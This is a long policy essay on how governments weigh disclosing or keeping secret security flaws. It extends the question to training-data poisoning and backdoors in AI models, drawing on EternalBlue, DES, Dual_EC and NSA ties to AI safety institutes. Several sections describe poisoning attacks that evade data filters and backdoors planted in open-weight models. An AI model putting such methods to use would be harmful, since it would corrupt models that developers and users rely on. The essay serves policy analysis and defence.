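The United States and Britain both claim to disclose the great majority of the flaws they find. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the British and American defaults meant "releasing over 90 percent of the vulnerabilities we find".

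Outsiders cannot check these figures, because neither agency publishes the number of flaws it found or kept. The percentages also give every flaw equal weight, so an agency could disclose 91 minor flaws and keep nine that give access to every Windows computer. They do not show when disclosure happened either. An agency could use a flaw for years, report it once it was no longer needed, and count it as disclosed.

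Some evidence suggests that delays happen. In early 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first public count produced under Congress's requirement. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year. The count did not include the number of flaws still secret, so nobody could work out what share had been disclosed.

### EternalBlue

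EternalBlue was an NSA tool that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. Former officials told Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some had worried about what would happen if others obtained it, and had discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The agency kept the tool because it was extraordinarily productive, and one former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal".

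In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Once the NSA realised that EternalBlue was at risk, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. This was a fairly good outcome for such a theft, because the patch came before the leak.

On 12 May, two months after the patch came out, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, mostly machines whose owners had not installed the patch. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, and the health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

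NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence had tampered with the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program, and the malware spread to companies around the world. A White House estimate, reported by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, put the damage at $10 billion. The security company Flashpoint (2017) reports that both attacks spread through the same Windows flaw, but NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach patched computers. An earlier warning to Microsoft would therefore have prevented only some of the damage.

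If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most of WannaCry would probably have been prevented, because users would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months.

An agency can also lose a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group widely linked to China had been using a version of related NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. EternalBlue, which the NSA eventually reported to Microsoft, could count towards the 91%.

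### China's reporting rule

China, by contrast, has since September 2021 required companies that learn of a flaw in their product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, except by agreement, and may not give them to foreigners other than the product's maker. The state therefore often learns of a flaw before anyone has had time to fix it.

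*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the reports with a national emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. This shows that the Ministry of State Security has access to the reports, but not that it has used any particular one. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the groups may simply have become more skilled.

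Companies have reason to take the rule seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast amount of software, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

If a state AI institute required companies to report weaknesses in their training, and an intelligence agency could read the reports, foreign companies would have good reason to fear that the agency might exploit those weaknesses.

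### How often does someone else find the flaw?

The case for secrecy depends on nobody else finding the flaw. Two studies measured this in 2017 and got rather different answers.

The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private group's exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the group sold into the grey and white markets. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. On average an exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than 18 months and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

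In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used developers' own records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all serious. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, but it varied widely between products.

| Sample | Flaws | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| Private group's exploits, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.7% within a year |
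| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |

Much of the gap comes from what the two teams counted. RAND's Ablon and Bogart measured how often a privately held flaw became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any case where two people reported the same flaw. Bug hunters often use the same tools and chase the same rewards, so they tend to find the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* gives one explanation for RAND's low rate, which is that private groups look for different flaws. RAND's sample also consisted of flaws that someone had turned into a working exploit, while some of the flaws in the other sample may not be exploitable.

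The records that Herr and colleagues used could also understate how often flaws are rediscovered, because people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, and later discoveries go uncounted. Even so, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

Their first version, from July 2017, had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicate reports from Google's own testing software. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that this version also estimated that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers were using might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. The October revision dropped this estimate because nobody outside government knows which flaws it keeps secret. The only direct glimpse of them is the Shadow Brokers' leak. Someone else had already found one of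 the five serious flaws in that leak, but five is too few to show much.

Even at RAND's lower rate, the risk of discovery grows with the number of flaws an agency keeps secret and how long it keeps them. If each of ten secret flaws has a 5.7% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that outsiders find at least one that year is about 44% (1 − 0.943¹⁰). The chance that they find a single flaw within five years, the time the NSA kept EternalBlue, is about 25% if the rate stays constant.

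These rates are probably too low now. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and connects the increase to AI. Lawfare reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older and open-weight models to rediscover flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a programmer's account of AI agents finding an exploit with only a rough idea of what it was about. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes what this could mean for agencies that keep a stock of secret flaws. If others find a flaw sooner, the agency gets less use from keeping it secret, and users face the danger earlier.

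### Is a weakness in training like a flaw in software?

Suppose an institute finds that one company's data filter misses poisoned text written in a particular style. The institute can tell the company privately, and the company can repair its filter, perhaps within days. Existing procedures would suit this case fairly well, except that the repair protects only future models. Any poisoned text that got through earlier may still affect a model already in use.

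The 250-document result is harder to fit in because it concerns how models learn, so there is no product to patch and no single company to notify. If it holds for larger models, every developer has the problem, including those in rival states. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts weaknesses in generative AI into 31 classes and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many arise from the data or the learning process. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* adds that a flaw in one system often appears in others with similar data or a similar design.

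Cryptography is a closer comparison than Windows, because many products rely on the same mathematics. *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the two companies confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The companies had worked separately, so this is a case of rediscovery. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that they are withholding their methods, and that the remedy is to move to different cryptography rather than patch the old kind. Organisations can do this because a replacement already exists, whereas developers have no replacement for training models on enormous amounts of text.

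In an older case, the state protected one product and kept the general method of attack secret. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, while working on what became the US encryption standard. The NSA already knew of it. IBM strengthened its cipher and, after talking to the NSA, kept quiet about the reason. Academics published the method only around 1990, and it broke other ciphers, including FEAL, whose designers had known nothing about it. An institute that quietly helped one AI company resist a new kind of poisoning would leave other companies exposed in the same way.

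Repair is also less certain for a model than for software. Microsoft could test its patch and know that it closed the hole, whereas the teams in the TrojAI programme found no way to be sure that a backdoor was completely gone. If the weights are public, the developer can release a better version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. WannaCry did so much damage because users hadn't installed a patch released two months earlier. Someone running an old copy of an open-weight model may never replace it, and other people may have built new models from it.

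If CAISSI found a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model, it would gain little by telling the developer first, since the developer might have planted it. CAISSI would need to warn users, and an intelligence agency might object that the warning would show the Chinese what American testers can detect. The equities process has criteria for weighing such an objection, but it usually ends with a private message to the product's maker, which would not help here.

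A stolen poisoning method is less dangerous than a stolen software exploit in one respect, because it takes longer to use. A thief can use a software exploit the same day, but poisoning a model means planting the poison, waiting for a developer to collect it, and waiting again for the model to train. If the institute learns of the theft quickly, developers may have months to change their filters. But new filters don't help with models that someone has already poisoned.

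Most proposals for reform so far have been about ordinary software. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the US equities process must change because AI is finding so many software flaws, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for updates. Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse described in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, handles software flaws that AI discovers.

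The proposals for flaws in AI itself concern how people report them. Stanford HAI's framework includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and of developers' efforts to fix them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source platform that sends reports to developers, vendors and government agencies. Neither is a procedure for deciding whether a government may keep a flaw secret for its own use, and there seems to be no prominent proposal for such a procedure for weaknesses in training.

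If a government did write such a policy, it could copy the presumption of disclosure and the yearly review almost unchanged. It should also publish how many weaknesses it keeps secret and for how long, which neither country does for software. EternalBlue is a reason to prepare the warning and the repair on the day the secret begins, in case someone steals it. The fixed deadlines would not carry over so well, because they depend on somebody being able to produce a patch. The government would have to decide separately how long to keep quiet about a weakness that nobody can yet repair. The 2017 rediscovery rates don't carry over either, and nobody has measured the rate for attacks on training. It may well be higher, since university groups publish on the same few methods and can test them on the same open models.

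The original American procedure of 2010 also exempted flaws found through open, unclassified research with federal funding, although researchers still had to notify the secretariat. A similar rule would suit a state AI institute, because it could then publish a poisoning study without first asking the NSA whether it wanted the result kept secret.

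## Can an institute work with an intelligence service and stay trusted?

An exemption from the equities process would let an institute publish its own studies without asking the NSA first, but the two agencies could still want different things. Suppose CAISSI finds a style of poisoned text that gets past every data filter it tests. CAISSI would want every developer to fix its filter, including Chinese developers, because American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. The NSA might prefer the Chinese filters to stay vulnerable, so that it could plant a backdoor in a model that a Chinese ministry uses. It would be hard to satisfy both, since Chinese developers would probably hear about a fix that dozens of other companies had made.

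There is no public evidence that any agency has asked for this, but intelligence services have corrupted products at the factory before. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Greg Miller reported in *The Washington Post* in 2020 that the company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and that the agencies rigged the machines in order to read the messages sent with them.

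Trust matters because neither AISI nor CAISSI can make a company open its training pipeline. A company that thinks a spy agency will read the results can refuse, and foreign developers can ignore an institute's advice if they suspect its motives.

### DES: secret advice that helped

The NSA has advised on public American encryption standards for half a century, and two of those standards provide conflicting evidence about whether to trust it.

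The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its designers at IBM already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. The attacker has the target's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. Some patterns of difference are more common than others, and the attacker uses them to work out parts of the key.

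*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how the IBM team, which included Coppersmith, defended against this attack. Much of the scrambling happens in eight tables, each of which turns six bits into four. The team chose the tables by strict rules. For example, if two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, so that small differences spread quickly. As a result, the attack needs more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker chooses and the target's own machine encrypts, which makes it useless in practice.

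IBM published the tables but not the rules. After talks with the NSA, it decided that explaining the rules would reveal the attack and end the United States' lead in cryptography. Many people suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trap door, and Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel that suspicion. Biham and Shamir, who had rediscovered the attack, confirm in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the IBM team kept it secret for 18 years.

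Some of the NSA's advice weakened the standard. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and the standard's 56-bit key proved too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another. An agency with very large computers could have done this years earlier, though nobody has shown that the NSA did.

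### Dual_EC: a standard with a suspected backdoor

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it combines the state with one public constant to make an output, and with a second public constant to make the next state. An attacker who sees an output should not be able to work out the state. But an attacker who also knows a hidden relation between the two constants can calculate the next state from the output.

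A toy version shows why. Its public constants are 5 and 10, and it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. Somebody who knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³ can cube the output, 17, and get a remainder of 14. That is the next state, so they can calculate every later output, starting with 13.

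The real generator replaces powers with points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. If *s* is the state and *P* and *Q* are the public points, the output comes from *sQ* and the next state from *sP*. Someone who knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ* can multiply the output point *sQ* by *e* to get *sP*, and from that the next state. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 candidates, which takes a computer very little time.

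Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *e* from *P* and *Q*. But whoever picked the points could have picked *e* first and derived one point from the other. The standard did not explain where *Q* came from, and companies that wanted government certification had to use the published points.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed this at a conference in August 2007. They needed only about 32 bytes of output to recover the state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and they could not have proved it without the number *e*. NIST kept the method in its standard for more than six years after their warning.

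In September 2013, news organisations published reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The reports claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into a cryptographic method, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. A timeline by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, shows that NIST advised the public that autumn to stop using it. NIST withdrew its support for the method in April 2014.

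FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that few people used Dual_EC because experts had long suspected it. But the security company RSA made it the default in a toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

The firewall maker Juniper also used Dual_EC, with its own *Q*. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had altered its software. The following year, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, which would have let them read encrypted traffic if they knew the hidden relation. The NSA's preferred design had thus made it possible for someone else to take over a backdoor by changing one number.

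### What the 2014 review told NIST

NIST asked its advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had happened, and the board recruited outside experts including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and Vint Cerf, a pioneer of the internet. NIST told them that it had examined the algorithm and the process behind the standard but had not held a formal investigation. The board's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), found that NIST had been open with the reviewers but that its procedures had been weak. Computerworld described the findings more bluntly, reporting that NIST had too little expertise in parts of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, so it ignored the concerns people raised in 2006.

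The board advised NIST to hire more specialists, hold open competitions for new standards where possible, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it. The board did not tell NIST to stop talking to the NSA. NIST explains that a 2002 law requires it to consult other agencies, such as the NSA.

NIST has since recovered a good deal of trust. It chose its post-quantum standards, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, through a public contest that began in 2016, and organisations around the world are adopting them. But distrust of the NSA was still causing trouble for NIST in 2022, nine years after the Snowden disclosures, when Daniel Bernstein, a well-known cryptographer, sued NIST for records about the NSA's part in that contest.

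The NSA advised on both DES and Dual_EC, and both standards contained numbers that nobody explained. When each was new, outsiders had no good way to tell whether those numbers strengthened or weakened it. The numbers in DES made it stronger, while those in Dual_EC probably made it useless against the NSA.

A state AI institute could put developers in the same position. Suppose it recommends a data filter, and an intelligence service supplied some of the rules but won't explain them. Those rules might catch a foreign attack that only the service knows about, or they might leave a gap for the service's own poisoned data. A developer could test the filter against known attacks, but not for a gap it hadn't thought of. If the institute publishes the filter and explains each rule, outsiders can look for gaps, but the institute can't use rules the service wants to keep secret.

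### Inside the spy agency or outside it?

The United States and Britain put cyber defence inside an agency that also spies on foreign communications, while Germany and France assign the two jobs to separate agencies.

| Defensive agency | Founded | Where it sits | Who spies on foreign communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (United States) | 1952 | Defense Department | The NSA itself |
| NCSC (Britain) | 2016 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
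| BSI (Germany) | 1991 | Interior ministry | Mainly the BND, the foreign intelligence service |
| ANSSI (France) | 2009 | Under the prime minister, through the defence and security secretariat | Mainly the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service |

In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden disclosures recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a new agency within the Defense Department. The group, which included a former deputy director of the CIA, thought some of the NSA's missions conflicted with one another. It also advised the government not to undermine encryption standards.

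In February 2016, by contrast, the NSA announced that it would merge its defensive and spying directorates because its director, Michael Rogers, wanted them to work more closely together. In 2019 the agency partly restored the old division by setting up a separate Cybersecurity Directorate, although a single director remained in charge of both missions.

Separation from the intelligence service has not freed Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, from the conflict. The interior ministry oversees both the BSI and the federal police, who want to get into suspects' computers and phones. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the police with surveillance software while the agency publicly denied it. A ministry can therefore compromise a defensive agency's independence, as a spy agency can.

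Separate agencies can still exchange information. The BSI hosts a national centre where it works with the BND and other services, and ANSSI has a similar arrangement with French intelligence. France built its AI institute, INESIA, around several existing bodies including ANSSI, so the institute can use the expertise of a security agency that does not spy.

These examples don't show which arrangement protects a country better, because the four countries differ in size, budget and enemies, and outsiders can count few of the attacks that a successful defence prevents. The case for separating defence from intelligence is stronger on trust, because a company that reports a flaw to ANSSI is dealing with an agency that does not break into foreign networks.

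CAISI and AISI are both outside their countries' intelligence agencies, so they formally resemble the German and French model. In practice, their independence depends on how much they rely on the NSA and GCHQ.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in judging commercial AI models in June 2026, through Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up this procedure:

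1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead work on a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of several bodies they consult.
2. The NSA's director decides which models count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. It may also work with the government to choose those partners.

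The third step is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The second step is not voluntary, and Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

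Section 3 covers what a model can do, not whether anyone tampered with its training. A model secretly loyal to a foreign government would fall outside it if the model were only mediocre at hacking. The NSA could look for planted flaws during its 30 days, if the terms of access allowed that, but the order doesn't give it training data or records. It would be evaluating the finished model, with the weaknesses described earlier.

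The order still affects attack research, because it makes the NSA a main point of contact for the companies whose help an institute would need. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to running a model on a classified network. The White House had told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models.

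Defense One also cites reporting by *The New York Times* that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency that decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking therefore also has uses for such a model. Neither use involves tampering with training, but an agency with both interests would face the same choice over a training attack.

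### How close are the NSA and CAISSI?

In November 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, began chairing a task force on AI and national security that included the NSA. Its current mandate from NIST requires it to work with the intelligence agencies.

Their most visible joint product is the October 2026 guidance on incidents in training and evaluation, described above. The NSA (2026) took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center. This sort of co-operation should do little to reduce trust in CAISSI, because the guidance is public and voluntary, and anyone can judge whether its ten practices are sensible.

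VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name his sources, but if they are right, the programme is less voluntary than the order says.

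In October 2026 Trump also announced a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. CAISSI has no permanent leader, so a company that wants a decision from the American government has good reason to go to the intelligence agencies first.

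### A test with real secrets

In 2026, AI companies found cryptographic weaknesses, which tested whether they trusted an agency that both breaks and protects codes. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the American AI institute that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA has a very strong reason to keep such findings secret, because its work includes reading foreign messages.

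On 2 December the NSA (2026) and two other agencies publicly warned that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA lists encryption methods to remove without saying that anyone has weakened them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described close consultation with the government on "what to disclose and when".

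To its credit, the NSA gave up some possible intelligence by urging people to upgrade. But VandeHei reports that the private discussions began in the summer, so the agency probably had months to study the weaknesses before the public heard of them. He also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. There is no evidence that the NSA exploited the weaknesses in the meantime, but outsiders could not expect to see any. IBM's team took 18 years to explain what it had done with DES.

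The episode also suggests that the leading American companies trust the NSA with extremely sensitive findings, or feel they have little choice. It is weaker evidence about foreign companies, which have more reason to fear that the NSA would exploit what they reveal.

### AISI, the NCSC and GCHQ

AISI belongs to a science ministry, but it has had links to British intelligence from the start. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board in 2023 included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The NCSC helped AISI tighten its controls after the July 2026 incident. Any government department might ask for such help with its own security, and it required no company to reveal anything to GCHQ.

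AISI also seems to pass on access to models. The Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that the NSA's British counterparts confirmed that they had access to Mythos through AISI. Anthropic presumably agreed to this, but a company that lends AISI a model may also be lending it to an intelligence agency. The company would be more reluctant to lend a replica pipeline on the same terms, because anyone with a copy of the pipeline could learn which poison would get through.

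### The case for working closely together

The best argument for working closely with intelligence agencies is that they know things an institute can't find out. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before academics published it. Without that knowledge, IBM might have adopted weaker tables, and banks would have used a cipher that foreign agencies could break. An institute that avoided intelligence agencies would mostly prepare for already published attacks.

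Agencies can also say who is attacking. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were running large campaigns to train their own models on the outputs of American ones. An agency could similarly warn an institute that a foreign service was planting text in a particular dataset. The institute could then reproduce the attack on its own models and tell developers which filters stop it. They could do this better together than alone, because it takes both the agency's knowledge of the attacker and the institute's knowledge of training.

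It is less clear that the NSA knows more than outsiders about poisoning models. It was far ahead of academics in cryptography in the 1970s, but most of the leading work on AI now happens in companies, and university groups regularly publish attacks on training. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, but he is describing tests of what models can do and a possible encryption crisis, not poisoning.

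Another advantage is staff with security clearances. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so somebody else has to examine a model that the armed forces run on a secret network. Defense One (2026) describes a case that shows why such work is valuable and hard to check. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. *The Economist*'s defence editor later cited an American official as saying that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an exercise to test internal networks. Few people outside the government can tell which account is right.

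Politicians who favour early access for spies don't necessarily want them in sole charge. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking, but also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises CAISI as a trusted resource for AI companies and credits its partnerships with them. If that is right, the government would lose something useful by folding the institute into the NSA.

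Intelligence agencies also have secure buildings, which would suit experiments with dangerous backdoors, although such buildings did not prevent the theft of EternalBlue. The agencies are short of facilities for the newest chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud. This shortage hardly matters for experiments on small models, which need only one or two machines in a locked room, but an institute might find more computing power elsewhere for larger ones.

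An agency responsible for both spying and defence sometimes chooses defence when it could have chosen spying. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and had reported it to Microsoft. The flaw would have let an attacker make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. However, the agency chooses which of these cases to publicise.

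Most of these benefits come from information that the agency gives the institute. A few cleared staff could receive a warning and turn it into an experiment without exposing any company's secrets. Companies have more to fear from information going the other way, especially details of unrepaired weaknesses. An institute could therefore accept much help from an intelligence service while promising companies not to pass on such details without their consent. The promise would be more credible if it were backed by law, because a minister or president could otherwise overrule the institute.

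The institute would also need enough experts to check the intelligence service's claims. AISI could probably check claims about attacks on training, but CAISI would struggle to do so on its much smaller budget. CAISI is also part of NIST, which accepted Dual_EC when it had too few cryptographers to question the NSA.

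## What should be published and what kept secret?

Even an institute that keeps its distance from intelligence agencies has to decide who to tell about its findings, because a description of an attack helps attackers as well as defenders. Suppose AISI finds a way to poison web text so that the backdoor survives post-training, which the 250-document study did not achieve. AISI could tell everyone, a few companies, or nobody outside government.

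### Five ways to handle a finding

If AISI publishes everything, including its methods, the news reaches everyone who trains models. Small companies, university groups and the makers of open-weight models gain most, because nobody is likely to brief them privately. Other researchers can repeat the experiment to check AISI's results. Attackers gain too. A foreign intelligence service might have worked out the method anyway, but a small group with a grudge probably couldn't have. Users of existing models lose, because a better filter protects only models trained later.

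AISI could publish the result without the method. Developers would know that post-training doesn't protect them, but they couldn't search their data for the poison, and everyone would have to take AISI's word for the result. A skilled attacker would learn that the attack is possible and might start looking for the method. Withholding the method made more sense for the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, because people can switch to different cryptography without knowing how anyone broke the old kind. But developers would find it much harder to build a filter for poison they had never seen.

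Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days. A developer could improve a filter in that time, but its customers might keep using models trained with the old filter for a year or more. AISI would also have to choose whom to tell early, and any developer it left out would be exposed during the delay without knowing it.

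If AISI disclosed an attack only to companies and set no date for publishing it, large developers would gain an advantage over smaller competitors. University researchers, who build many of the detectors, would keep testing them against older attacks. The attack might also leak, since the engineers who maintain filters at several companies would have to know about it.

Classification restricts a finding to people with security clearance. This makes the finding harder to steal but delays repairs if the engineers who maintain the filters have no clearance. Intelligence agencies would gain most, because they could study the method and perhaps use it while developers did not know about it.

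### Why publish the 250-document study?

Anthropic knew that publishing the 250-document study might encourage someone to try the attack, and explained why it was published anyway. Its main argument is that an attacker has to plant the poison before the developer collects the data, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model with the attack in mind. Anthropic therefore calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". It also didn't want developers to be surprised by an attack they had thought impossible. And it expected attackers to learn little, because the harder problems are getting text into the training data and designing a backdoor that survives post-training.

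The argument about timing holds for an outsider who poisons some web pages and waits. It is weaker for an employee who can read the filters and add data late, and it doesn't apply to the attacker in *SilentCall*, who trains the model and uploads it. It also assumes inspection works. Clarke and colleagues made poison that looked harmless until they mixed it with clean data, so a developer who knows about an attack may still find nothing. Developers also collect new web data for later models, which gives an attacker who has read about the latest filter another chance.

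The claim that attackers would learn little is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same account, where Anthropic says that needing 250 documents instead of millions makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". If so, publishing the number helped attackers somewhat, particularly amateurs who had assumed they would need millions. The number is still probably more useful to defenders. An attacker can plant as much text as possible without knowing it, but a developer deciding how accurate a filter must be needs to know how little poisoned text an attack requires.

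On balance, the researchers were right to publish. Their backdoor produced only gibberish, earlier researchers had already described the technique, and nobody had shown that it would survive realistic post-training. The imagined AISI method would be a harder case, because it would remove one of the obstacles that made the original study fairly safe to publish.

### The case for classifying results

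In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which security firms would try to poison frontier models. They want more secrecy for these exercises. They would classify the results to avoid creating "roadmaps for adversaries" and share anonymised lessons with the companies that take part.

They model this on Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The team found the defences inadequate, and the exercise led to the creation of what later became US Cyber Command. A secret result can therefore change what a government does. But Eligible Receiver mostly tested systems that the government ran or could influence, whereas private companies train the leading AI models.

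The proposal conflicts less with the 250-document study than it might seem to. An exercise on one company's replica pipeline reveals which poison gets past that company's filter, and few people outside the company have a good reason to know this. The 250-document study was about how models learn in general. Because AISI and Anthropic published it, Banerjee and Aarne could use its result to estimate how accurate filters must be.

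Anonymising the lessons would do little at first, because Banerjee and Aarne suggest a pilot with one or two companies. If two took part, each would know whose weakness it was reading about. A single company would have no other participant to share lessons with, and in either case companies outside the pilot would not receive the lessons.

Most of these results also may not need to be classified. Security firms routinely test companies' networks and keep the reports confidential by contract, without requiring everyone involved to have a security clearance. An institute could do the same, and classify only results that depend on information from intelligence agencies or that an attacker could use without further work.

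### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to compare these choices is to estimate how many attacks each would allow before developers have a defence:

expected attacks = yearly chance of an attack × years until a defence

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| What the institute does | Yearly chance of an attack | Years until a defence | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the finding | 5% | 6 | 0.30 |
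| Publishes, and a defence follows quickly | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Publishes, with no quick defence | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Shares it privately with developers | 6% | 2 | 0.12 |

In this example, publishing makes an attack four times as likely in any year. Publishing is therefore better than withholding only if it cuts the wait for a defence to less than a quarter of its length, from six years to under 18 months.

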